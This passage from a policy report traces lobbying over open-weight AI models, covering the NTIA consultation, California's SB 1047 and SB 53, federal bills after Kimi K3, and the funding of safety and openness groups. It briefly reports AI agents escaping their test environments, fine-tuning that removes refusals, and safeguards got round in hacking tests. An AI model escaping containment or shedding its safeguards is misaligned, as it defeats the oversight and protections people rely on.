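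OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not ask for restrictions either, although they sell closed models and would have gained from a ban on free competitors. This is evidence against the theory that the call for limits was a scheme by closed developers, but only weak evidence, because a company that wanted a ban would have good reason not to say so in a public letter. The Open Source Initiative's list of "compelling responses" does not show the balance of opinion, since it leaves out both MIRI and the Center for AI Policy.

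### Counting the comments

The policy writer Dean Ball used two AI models to estimate how many of the 332 comments supported each side, and published the results in *Open-Source AI has Overwhelming Support*, a post on his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He gave all the comments, more than half a million words, to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in a single request and to Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in batches. Both models estimated that about 80% of the comments broadly favoured open-source AI.

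Ball said he had not had time to check this by hand. His own impression was closer to 70%, and he thought ambiguous comments might explain the difference. Lowering the estimate from 80% to 70% would reduce the majority from about 266 of the 332 comments to about 232, and increase the minority by half, from about 66 to about 100.

Two models agreeing does not make the estimate much more reliable, because they read the same texts and may make the same mistakes, such as treating any praise of openness as support for it. The larger problem is that the count has only two sides, so the person or software doing the counting has to decide where to put people whose views fit neither. Ball counted as supporters many people who thought the most advanced models should stay closed at first and become open after a delay. Seger and colleagues had suggested something similar for dangerous models, in a paper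 that argued against publishing them.

Ball's method took about an hour, most of which he spent collecting the files, and he was open about its limits. A better analysis would not have been hard. Half a million words takes about 33 hours to read at an ordinary speed. Two people could have sorted every comment into categories such as "no restrictions", "delay for the most advanced models" and "no release above a danger threshold", and then reported how often they agreed. Ball was not neutral, since he had submitted a comment himself and had just published an opinion piece against SB 1047, the California safety bill.

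Even a perfect count would not have measured public opinion as a poll does, because the respondents were not a random sample. They chose to take part, and to do so they had to know about the consultation, understand the subject and have time to write. A company that builds on open models had an immediate reason to respond. Someone who might one day suffer from an attack that an open model made easier had very little reason to, and probably didn't know the consultation existed.

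The total also depends on whether one counts documents, organisations or the people behind them. The joint letter of March 2024 had 47 signatories but was one comment. Some signatories, including the Open Source Initiative and the R Street Institute, also wrote separately. Meta and IBM sent their own comments, and so did their AI Alliance.

Ball concluded from his figures that openness should be the default and that people who wanted to ban open models, or forbid them above a threshold, should have to prove their case. There are good arguments for this position, but a majority among commenters does not justify it. Ball accepted that the minority was not necessarily wrong.

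### Monitoring without restriction

On 30 July 2024, the NTIA reported that the evidence was not good enough to show either that restrictions on open models were needed or that they never would be. It recommended that the government watch for risks but not restrict the models then available (NTIA 2024).

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) set out a fairly specific plan. The government would first gather evidence by supporting research and, if appropriate, compelling audits of powerful models, including closed ones. It would then measure how long open models took to match the best closed ones and set thresholds for reconsidering its approach. If the evidence became serious enough, it could restrict access to models or take another step, such as controlling the materials for biological weapons. Two years later, British and American measurements of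 the gap in hacking ability between open and closed models provided the kind of evidence the plan called for.

The NTIA also admitted that its plan had a weakness MIRI had stressed. Evidence that would justify a restriction might appear only after developers had built or released a model with the dangerous ability. The agency thought better research might give earlier warning.

The openness groups got most of what they had asked for. The NTIA used the marginal-risk test throughout its report, as the joint letter had urged, and advised against any immediate limit. The safety groups got a recommendation that the government prepare, and a statement that restrictions might be appropriate later. The NTIA could only advise, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the order that had commissioned the report.

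The NTIA said it had based its findings "in large part" on the comments and on its meetings with experts, which is more direct evidence of influence than any available for Brussels. But the nonprofits that won had the Chamber of Commerce, Meta, Google and Microsoft on the same side, and no commenter had solid evidence of serious harm to set against the benefits. The agency could have reached the same conclusion from the published research alone, since Kapoor and colleagues' framework for marginal risk was already available. Because the openness groups and the companies wanted the same outcome, this case is not a fair test of the groups' influence.

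### Who brings the evidence

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) studies the same kind of lobbying on a larger scale. It examines whether industry dominates AI policy by flooding agencies with technical information. The researchers collected 2,664 comments on 40 federal consultations about AI and used a language model to find every source the commenters cited. One of their search terms was "open model weights", so the 2024 consultation is probably among the 40, but they do not report its results separately.

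Businesses cited fewer sources in their comments than any other kind of organisation. Civil-society comments had 2.3 times as many citations as business comments of the same length, or about nine sources where a typical business comment had about four. Universities and government bodies cited roughly as many as civil society, and trade associations cited 1.7 times as many as business.

Tran and colleagues also counted how often commenters cited their own organisation's work. More than half of the organisations did so at least once, and businesses were no more likely to than nonprofits. But 38 commenters, about 5% of the total, accounted for 54.8% of all self-citations, an average of about 55 each. Thirteen of the 38 were civil-society groups, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations.

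These figures suggest that public-interest groups, like companies, give regulators research as well as opinions. They also suggest that a small number of organisations, from all sides, supply regulators with a large amount of their own research. This fits how the campaigns over open models look from outside, where a few groups write the long submissions and many others sign letters.

The study can't show who had influence, because Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether any citation affected a regulator, partly because many of the consultations never led to a rule. They cite research by Alexander Love on 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Love thought that agencies often mention comments to make a rule easier to defend in court. Other research they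 cite found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have a disproportionate effect on final rules. A company may write a short comment with few sources because it has already met the officials, and Tran and colleagues note that industry has large advantages in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress.

The researchers call civil-society groups "honest brokers", meaning people who widen the choices open to a policymaker, but their data are too limited to support that label. A comment with 60 footnotes can still be one-sided, and the researchers did not record which policies each comment supported or how it used its sources. Their measure of self-citation also misses cases where a nonprofit cites a friendly study by another group with the same funder, which would look like independent evidence.

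The researchers started with 13,698 comments and removed 10,452 that were under two pages long, of which individuals had written at least 8,327. This was reasonable because short comments rarely contain citations, but the result describes organisations and leaves out most of the private citizens who took part. One of the paper's statistical models also covers all 2,664 comments but lists 26 consultations instead of 40, a discrepancy the paper does not explain.

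## Campaigns in California and Congress, 2024 to 2026

While the NTIA was working on its report in 2024, California's legislature was considering a bill that would have imposed binding requirements on developers. Several of the same groups made their arguments about open models there too.

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in early 2024. Three nonprofits sponsored the bill, which in California means that they helped develop and promote it. They were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund; Encode Justice, a youth group now called Encode; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy. Even the AI Alliance, which fought the bill, accepted that it did not single out open-source development, but some of the bill's duties were much easier to meet with a closed model than with an open one.

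### The shutdown duty and modified copies

SB 1047 covered only models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and over $100 million of computing power to train. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth as many operations, so the bill targeted models that did not exist yet. Developers of covered models would have to write a safety plan before training, test the model before release and, in the final version, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

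The bill also required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". In *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, published in May 2024, the AI Alliance interpreted this as stopping the model and every model derived from it. A developer can't do that after publishing the model's weights. The AI Alliance thought the bill seemed intended to freeze open-source AI at its 2024 level.

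The duties on modified copies were a more lasting problem. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* used Meta's Llama as an example. Meta probably can't stop people from fine-tuning away the model's refusals, so if it had to certify that modified versions were safe too, the only way to comply might be not to publish the weights. Some supporters of the bill thought it should have that effect.

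The AI Alliance said it would prefer that lawmakers regulate risky uses of AI rather than models. If they insisted on regulating models, it wanted them to limit developers' duties to what developers control, add exceptions for open-source models, and fix an exemption for models without dangerous abilities, because developers had to claim it before they had a trained model to test.

On 8 August Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face sent Wiener a joint letter (Mozilla, 2024). They supported the bill's goals and its plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. But they argued that the developer of a general-purpose tool cannot guarantee what other people will do with it, just as the maker of a word processor can't promise that nobody will write a ransom note on it. The comparison is weak, because a word processor gives a kidnapper very little help, and the bill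 was about models that could make a catastrophe possible. Their objection to "reasonable assurance", the standard that developers had to meet, was stronger. The bill defined the phrase partly as not meaning certainty, which gave developers little idea of how much testing would be enough.

Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and the Chamber of Progress, also opposed the bill, as did the AI researcher Andrew Ng. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice told Fortune (2024) that the group had not expected such a massive counter-offensive.

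### What the amendments fixed

Transformer reported that Wiener had promised early on to apply the shutdown duty only to models in the developer's possession, and not to hold developers responsible for models that someone else had significantly fine-tuned. It was difficult to decide what counted as significant. According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, an early amendment moved responsibility to whoever fine-tuned a model with more than 25% of the computing power used to train it. In June the Assembly committee replaced the percentage with a fixed number of operations, and in August Wiener added a minimum cost. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* described the August changes for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The table compares the main objections with the bill that the legislature passed, *Senate Bill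 No. 1047* (2024).

| Objection | Who raised it | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can shut down downloaded copies | AI Alliance, California Chamber of Commerce | The duty covers only copies the developer controls |
| Developers must answer for other people's modifications | AI Alliance, Mozilla, EleutherAI, Hugging Face | They still must, unless the fine-tuning is very large and costs over $10 million |
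| "Reasonable assurance" is too vague | Mozilla, EleutherAI, Hugging Face | "Reasonable care", a standard that courts already use |
| Developers can't claim an exemption before training | AI Alliance, California Chamber of Commerce | No exemption, so the duties apply to every covered model |
| A new state agency could choose which models to cover | Mozilla, EleutherAI, Hugging Face | An existing agency has that power, but can't change the $100 million minimum |
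| The definition of "open-source" is too narrow | Mozilla, EleutherAI, Hugging Face | The list of definitions omits the term |
| Open models need their own exceptions | AI Alliance | None |

The shutdown objection was fully met by the end, and the committee told the open-source community it could "rest easy". Developers' duties to secure a model and report safety incidents also applied only to copies they controlled.

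The August amendments did not change the rule on release. A developer still could not publish a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model, or a modified copy, would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The amendments therefore did more for people who adapt open models than for companies that publish them. A start-up that spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would have no duties under the bill, and no agency could change that, but the original developer would still have to consider how the start-up, or a criminal, might modify its model.

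The committee had recognised this problem in June. It cited OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models process). GPT-4's original training reportedly used 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. The bill made developers responsible for modifications that used up to about 30% of the computing power needed to train the smallest covered model, and the committee doubted that anyone could guarantee a model's safety over that range. It responded by letting regulators change the fine-tuning threshold starting in 2027.

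Other changes limited the developer's responsibility. It would not be liable if a criminal could have built an equally dangerous model without its help. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count either. These changes in effect added a marginal-risk test to the bill. The test partly avoided the rising-baseline problem, because information available only from other covered models did not count as available elsewhere. Calvin explained that the bill would still cover a model that pieced together obscure virology papers to help someone make and release a biological weapon.

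Under the final bill, a company could probably have published a very large model if thorough testing showed that even a version without safeguards gave little help in causing a catastrophe. If testing showed the opposite, the company would have had to keep the weights private. MIRI and the Center for AI Policy had asked the NTIA for much the same rule. By August, the main disagreement was over whether the law should ever forbid a release, which better drafting could not settle.

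Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024), issued after the bill passed, thanked Wiener for "many of the positive changes" but still expressed fears for open-source developers. Its main example was that the state could revise the computing threshold without any requirement to relax it as AI proved safe. The bill partly addressed this concern. It required the agency to update the threshold every year so that it applied to models posing a significant risk, and it did not allow the agency to cover models that cost less than $100 million to train. Few of the academics and small businesses that Mozilla worried about would ever spend that much, though they might use an open model from a company that did.

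The AI Alliance and the business coalition still wanted a veto after the amendments. The California Chamber of Commerce, a member of the coalition, argued in its *Floor Alert* (2024) that no amount of clarification could repair the bill and that the country needed a single national approach. The week before the August changes, a Meta representative had called the bill hard to fix, and the company declined to discuss the changes afterwards, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). The Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15 (Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*), and the Senate then approved the final version 29 to 9 (Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*).

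### Newsom's veto

Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected to regulating models based on their size and cost, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous and the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for basic tasks, and ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He did not mention open models. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

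Newsom's veto of SB 1047 gave the openness groups the result they wanted, but he shared only some of their reasons. Like Newsom, the AI Alliance had asked lawmakers to pay more attention to how people use AI. But Newsom also objected that the bill left out smaller models. Most open models are small, so a law that followed his advice could cover many more of them than SB 1047 would have. Mozilla and its allies had worried in August that the state would set the threshold for coverage too low.

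Newsom opened his veto message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which suggests that he was considering the state's industry. He may also have had reasons he did not state publicly. There is better evidence that Mozilla reached other politicians. House Science Committee Democrats published a letter that warned SB 1047 could cement the dominance of large AI companies and cited Mozilla's 2023 joint statement on openness.

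Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*). The three sponsors promised to keep working on safety legislation (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024).

### SB 53 drops the release rule

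After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for a policy framework, which they published in June 2025. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on their recommendations, and California enacted it on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the bill as much narrower than SB 1047.

SB 53 keeps the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold but applies most of its requirements only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. Smaller developers above the computing threshold publish a shorter report. Both groups must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers and revives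 the plan for CalCompute.

A developer can comply with SB 53 and still publish its weights. The law's text, in the online collection AGORA (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), counts making a model available for "modification" or "copying" as deployment, so an open release triggers the same reports as a closed one. Large developers must describe how they protect "unreleased" weights from theft, which implies that companies will release others. The law imposes no shutdown duty and does not ban risky releases.

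Modified copies of models still caused a small dispute. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, wanted SB 53 to state that a developer's duties end when an unaffiliated company substantially changes its model. Legislators had not added this by the September 2025 hearing. The issue matters less than it did in SB 1047, because SB 53 may require the original developer to report harm it discovers but doesn't require it to prevent other people's modifications.

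Opponents won other concessions during 2025. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Encode said the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*.

Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which had sponsored SB 1047, also sponsored SB 53, but the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a co-sponsor. Anthropic, unions and the University of California supported SB 53. Anthropic told the committee that the bill would formalise what it and other leading companies already did and avoid the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Three business groups that had opposed SB 1047 said they would oppose SB 53 unless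 legislators amended it further, while the Chamber of Progress remained opposed outright.

Mozilla, EleutherAI, Hugging Face and the AI Alliance had published letters and statements against SB 1047, but they are on neither side of the committee's list for SB 53. They may have given their views elsewhere, and the committee warned that some listed positions might be out of date. The most likely explanation for the change, though, is that SB 53 did not stop anyone from publishing weights.

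The business groups now complained that SB 53 was too lenient on small developers. They argued that coverage should depend on a model's risk instead of its developer's size, and cited DeepSeek, which publishes its weights, as a small company with a powerful model. That change would have brought more open-weight developers under the law. Legislators kept the revenue threshold, but acknowledged in the bill that models from smaller companies might need further legislation.

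### Kimi K3 and the lobbying in Washington

DeepSeek was used as an example in a California hearing, but Kimi K3 started a dispute in Washington. Officials were discussing limits on Chinese models in the week before Kimi K3 was available to download. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July 2026, according to *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026). With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model so far. After the release, a ban could keep the model out of American products but could not stop people from obtaining a copy.

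Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the prospect of sanctions on Chinese companies that distil American models, and Beijing threatened to retaliate against any penalties. Bessent also said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones. Axios pointed out that the United States had no detailed safety standards for its own models at the time. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that the White House preferred to ban particular models on national security grounds rather than all Chinese open models.

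Axios reported on 22 July that OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading American developers of closed models, were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and other critics said these warnings could lead to regulatory capture, because safety rules that make it harder to release open models would protect the largest companies from competition. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that progress by Chinese open-weight models was "not an argument against openness". The company wanted a national framework for evaluating new models quickly, but had not explained how open models would fit into it.

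The New York Times went further, reporting that both companies were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models. OpenAI had already signed the industry letter defending open weights. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, since the letter left out China and opposed only "premature" restrictions. OpenAI gave up little by signing it, and if Washington then restricted Chinese models, OpenAI would face less pressure on its prices and could keep publishing its own open models.

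Anthropic had not signed the letter. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", but that he could not endorse the letter because he disagreed with its claim that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards. He wanted all models, open and closed, to undergo mandatory safety testing before release, as Shepard and Eastland reported.

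Amodei's denial and the New York Times report can both be accurate, because a company can oppose a ban on open weights while asking for sanctions on Chinese companies or limits on particular models. Amodei publicly asked for action against distillation and tighter controls on chips. His denial addresses the claim that Anthropic wants to outlaw open models, but not the claim that it wants the government to hold back its cheapest competitors. The requests don't reveal the motive, because someone who thinks Chinese models are dangerous would ask for the same measures as someone who only wants to protect sales.

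Anthropic's record on state laws is some evidence in its favour. It endorsed a Massachusetts bill that would require independent tests for catastrophic risk every six months and let the state's attorney general sue developers that failed to comply. OpenAI endorsed a weaker version without these provisions. Anthropic would have to obey the stricter rules itself, so its support is hard to explain if it only wants to burden others. But rich companies can afford regular testing more easily than small ones.

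### The letter to the Senate

Concern in Washington shifted over the summer, as accounts spread of AI agents escaping their test environments and of whistleblowers at AI companies. On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's Republican and Democratic leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer. The text comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that signed it. The signatories asked for three things in any federal law on AI:

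- Government, not companies, should set binding safety standards for advanced AI.
- Independent evaluators should have to examine advanced models before companies deploy them, including inside the company.
- Federal rules should be a minimum that states may exceed.

The signatories never mentioned open weights, open source or China. They complained about companies that hide incidents with unreleased models and write their own safety rules, a description that best fits the large closed developers. This supports Scott Alexander's impression that most safety organisations had stayed quiet on open weights.

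The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode AI, the Future of Life Institute and FAR.AI signed, as did Malo Bourgon of MIRI as an individual. Safety groups made up only part of the coalition, which also included Consumer Reports, Common Cause, Public Citizen, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies.

Public Knowledge also signed, although it had defended open models in its 2024 comments to the NTIA. Those comments had also suggested testing and certification for open models, so signing was not a reversal, but it did endorse binding standards with no exception for open models. Whether those standards would limit open release depends on what they contain, which the signatories left to the government. Mozilla, EleutherAI, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation did not sign, nor did any other prominent defender of open models.

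### Open models in the federal bills

Congress advanced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, the bill most directly about open models, on 1 September 2026, according to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper that attacked it. The newspaper did not specify the step, which could be anything from a committee vote to passage by one chamber, but the bill had not become law. Sponsored by Representative Gabe Evans, it would promote the use of qualifying American open models and require regular public warnings about the risks of models from foreign adversaries, which Global Times called a double standard. The bill would not restrict open models. Americans could still download Kimi K3, so it is much milder than the bans that officials had discussed in July.

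The pending bills on frontier AI could affect open models more, although they mainly concern the most powerful systems of any kind. The original text of the FRONTIER Act seemed to pose no direct threat to open models, but the bill drew much the same complaint that Mozilla had made in California, that a regulator could change the thresholds later. In July Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, called for mandatory safety tests of the most advanced models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to meet him a week later. Bessent had also helped develop a proposal for an independent regulator that would vet models with advice from industry.

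A testing requirement that covers open and closed models alike can still favor one kind, depending on how testers handle safeguards. If they test every model with its safeguards on, an open model gets credit for refusals that users can easily remove. If they test every model with its safeguards off, a closed model could fail because of abilities that its developer can keep away from criminals. The most realistic method is to test each model in the form available to an attacker, with safeguards left on a closed model and removed from an open one. Under that method, the law could allow one company to sell access to its model while forbidding another to publish an equally capable one.

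Opponents of SB 1047 would call that a ban on advanced open models, and they would be right about models above the danger threshold. Its defenders can reply that the difference is real, since in the 2026 hacking tests simple techniques got round GLM-5.3's safeguards but not those of the Claude models. Whether a particular model was banned would depend on where the government set the threshold. Neither Amodei's proposal nor the September letter, as reported or published, gives one.

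The U.S. government could not make a foreign developer such as Moonshot wait for a test result, so it would have to act against American cloud companies that host the untested model or against businesses that use it.

### Who got what

In California the openness groups got most of what they needed, because developers may still publish their weights. The timing of the August 2024 amendments is the best evidence of their influence. In a letter on 8 August, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face objected to "reasonable assurance" and the new state agency, and a week later the amendments removed both. Calvin credited the changes to talks with open-source representatives, but also with industry and academics, and legislators had probably been preparing them before the letter arrived. The three organisations did not get the separate treatment of open models that they and the AI Alliance wanted, and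 Newsom did not adopt their arguments when he vetoed the bill.

The safety groups could not keep the power to stop a dangerous release, outside audits or the shutdown duty in the second bill. They did get public safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection, which give regulators more evidence for a stricter law. Since the governor vetoed the first bill and helped to shape the second, his office probably had more influence on the result than any campaigner.

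In SB 53, Anthropic got a law that matched its existing practice, as a company seeking regulatory capture might want, but the law gives it little protection against open competitors. SB 53 exempts smaller companies from most of its duties and treats open and closed releases alike. The restrictions on Chinese models that Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly sought would have helped them more.

The California Chamber of Commerce did not get the single national approach it wanted in 2024, and the groups behind the September letter want to prevent one that would override stronger state laws. SB 53 offers a limited compromise, as it allows the state to let developers meet its incident-reporting rules by following federal rules that are at least as strict. The dispute also matters to companies that publish weights, because California's law requires them to publish reports, while a federal law with a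 release test could stop them from publishing a model anywhere in the country.

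## Who pays for the campaigns

Among the groups that argued over open models in Brussels, Washington and Sacramento, most safety groups depend on a few people who made fortunes in technology, and most openness groups depend on companies that use or publish open software. Since 2025, AI executives and investors have also put large sums into elections. One of their political committees took in about $76 million in 14 months, at least 25 times the annual budget of EleutherAI.

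### Open Philanthropy's grants

The best-documented donor on the safety side is Open Philanthropy, which Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna fund. It recommends grants, and the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, pays many of them. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Tani (2025) reported in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that critical press coverage had bothered the organisation and that it hired experienced political communications staff at about the same time.

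Open Philanthropy recommended four grants to the Center for AI Safety. The first, in November 2022, was $5.16 million for general support, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*. In February 2023 it recommended $1.43 million for a philosophy fellowship, a workshop and competition prizes (Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes*), and in April another $4.03 million for general support. The last, in October 2023, was $1.87 million, which Open Philanthropy called an "exit grant" meant to cover about a year of operations.

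The four grants total just under $12.5 million. The last would have run out around October 2024, the month after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. All four went to the charity, not to its sister organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which sponsored the bill.

Research organisations received much more. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank, got $55 million before its launch in 2019 and $42 million in 2021, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). At the time, Open Philanthropy provided almost all of CSET's funding. CSET said it kept complete control over its research and recommendations.

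RAND, which ran the controlled study of biological attack planning, received at least six gifts:

- $5.5 million in April 2023, for a technology policy training programme and a research fund
- $10 million in May 2023, for biosecurity
- $10.5 million in October 2023, part of it for a new centre on China
- $6 million for its Technology and Security Policy Center
- $5 million and $2.5 million in 2024

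Open Philanthropy's grants to RAND total $39.5 million. Its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* describes the October gift as money for RAND's president, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion, and the pages for the other AI grants use similar wording. Matheny was CSET's founding director. In September 2023 he also joined the trust that helps to govern Anthropic, though RAND says he has no financial interest in the company. RAND is large and gets most of its income from the US government, so Open Philanthropy provides a far smaller share of its budget than of CSET's.

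The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains people in AI and biosecurity policy, then pays their salaries while they work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It grew out of a fellowship that Open Philanthropy ran. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* puts the cost of the 2022 group at $2,869,940, some of which went to the organisations that hosted the fellows. Horizon has since become independent. Granted AI, a website that compiles tax filings, lists $13.1 million in annual revenue for Horizon and $11.8 million in grants from Good Ventures.

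The Centre for the Governance of AI, which received $2.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2024, has a closer connection to the dispute over open weights than the other recipients. Its researchers led the 2023 paper by Seger and colleagues on the dangers of publishing highly capable models. None of the other recipients (RAND, CSET, Horizon and the Center for AI Safety) has made limits on open weights its main cause.

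Moskovitz also has a stake in the industry. He took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, and told Politico that any returns would go to his philanthropic work. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit, and says the money was a grant for safety work and bought no shares.

### Tallinn, Buterin and a group that ran out of money

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports many small AI safety organisations. He also led a 2021 investment round in Anthropic. The fund's grants are usually smaller than Open Philanthropy's. In its 2025 grant round, it directed $1 million of Tallinn's money to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, with another $22,000 in matching funds (Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center*).

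The largest gift to any safety group came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. In 2021 he gave the Future of Life Institute a holding of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency that its creators had sent him unasked. Politico reported in 2024 that the institute's tax return valued the gift at about $665 million. That is more than four times the combined amount that CSET, RAND and the Center for AI Safety are known to have received from Open Philanthropy.

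The valuation multiplies the number of coins by their price at the time, but nobody could have sold so many at once without pushing the price down. Even a fraction of that sum would make the institute one of the richest organisations in the field. Its earlier donors were more conventional and included Elon Musk, who gave $10 million in 2015.

In 2024 the Center for AI Policy was one of the two groups that asked the NTIA most directly to keep the weights of high-risk models private. By the spring of 2025 it was running out of money. That May its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, publicly appealed for donations and argued that donors who cared about AI safety were funding too much research and too little advocacy. The center did not raise enough to continue and closed later that year.

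One of these donors can therefore be active in the field without funding campaigns. Private foundations also have a reason to prefer research, because their grants earmarked for lobbying are taxed. MIRI, the other group that asked for strict limits, survived.

### Search revenue, dues and sponsors

Mozilla is far richer than most of its allies, but most of its money comes from companies that pay for a place in its browser. The Mozilla Foundation, a charity, owns the company that makes Firefox, and Google pays that company to be the browser's default search engine. Mozilla reported revenue of about $653 million for 2023, of which about $495 million was royalties, mostly from search engines.

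In May 2025, while a judge was deciding what to do about Google's search monopoly, Mozilla's chief financial officer, Eric Muhlheim, testified that Firefox brings in about 90% of the company's revenue and that Google provides about 85% of that, or roughly three-quarters of the total. That September the judge allowed Google to keep paying for default placement but banned exclusive contracts.

The Foundation's own campaigning budget is much smaller than these figures suggest. In November 2024, eight months after it helped organise the joint letter to the Commerce Department, the Foundation laid off about 30% of its staff and closed its advocacy division. It has kept supporting open models since then.

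The Linux Foundation earned about $290 million in 2024. A little over two-fifths came from membership dues and donations, and the rest came mainly from events, training and services to the projects it hosts. Top-level members, which have included Microsoft and Meta, pay $500,000 a year and get a seat on the board. The foundation publishes its membership list, but companies also pay separately into individual projects.

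The Open Source Initiative is much smaller, with an income of roughly $1 million a year or less. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have sponsored it. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, which does not sell AI models, paid for part of the work on the initiative's definition of open-source AI. Google's and Microsoft's main models do not meet that definition.

IBM and Meta have not published what they spend on the AI Alliance. Members contribute their own engineers to its projects, and the cost shows up, if anywhere, in the companies' research budgets.

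The Open-Source AI Foundation is the most opaque of the openness groups. It announced its $10 million advertising campaign in February 2025 under Brittany Kaiser, who had helped expose the data firm Cambridge Analytica. When Axios asked whether any technology giants were paying for the campaign, Kaiser answered "Not currently" and said that some of the five biggest had expressed interest (*Open source AI backers launch $10 million ad campaign*). She did not say who was paying. The heads of three smaller companies, OpenTeams, Eliza Labs and Quansight, supported the campaign in statements, but that isn't evidence that they paid for it.

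If the foundation spent the whole amount, its campaign cost more than three times EleutherAI's annual budget and perhaps ten times the Open Source Initiative's. The foundation, the least-known group in the movement, may therefore have had the most money to spend on persuading officials.

### EleutherAI

EleutherAI began as a group of researchers and hobbyists on the chat service Discord. They were angry that OpenAI had released GPT-3 without its code and decided to build an open alternative. The group became a nonprofit in early 2023. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) lists its backers as Open Philanthropy, the Omidyar Network, Hugging Face and Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion.

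This mix of funders doesn't match how either side sees the other. Hugging Face and Stability AI have a commercial interest in open models. Supporters of open models accuse Open Philanthropy, more often than any other funder, of wanting to restrict them. The Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, had supported antitrust lawsuits against Google, but in 2024 it had also bought a stake in Anthropic, saying it wanted to hold the company to its ethical commitments.

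EleutherAI has both opposed limits on open weights and worked to make open models safer. The Chronicle does not report how much each backer gave, so it is unclear whether EleutherAI depends on any one of them.

EleutherAI has a record of turning down money. Stella Biderman, its executive director, told the Chronicle that a prominent venture capitalist had offered to raise $100 million if the group gave up its charitable status. Its budget was under $3 million a year. Larger companies have hired away its staff at three or four times their pay. Foundations ask Biderman how they can be sure that EleutherAI won't "pull an OpenAI" by using their grants to get started and then turning into a business.

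### Leading the Future

The newest money goes to super PACs, political committees that must name their donors but may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. One of them, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 and wants a single federal framework that would override stricter state AI laws. It supports Democrats and Republicans through separate affiliates, Think Big and American Mission respectively.

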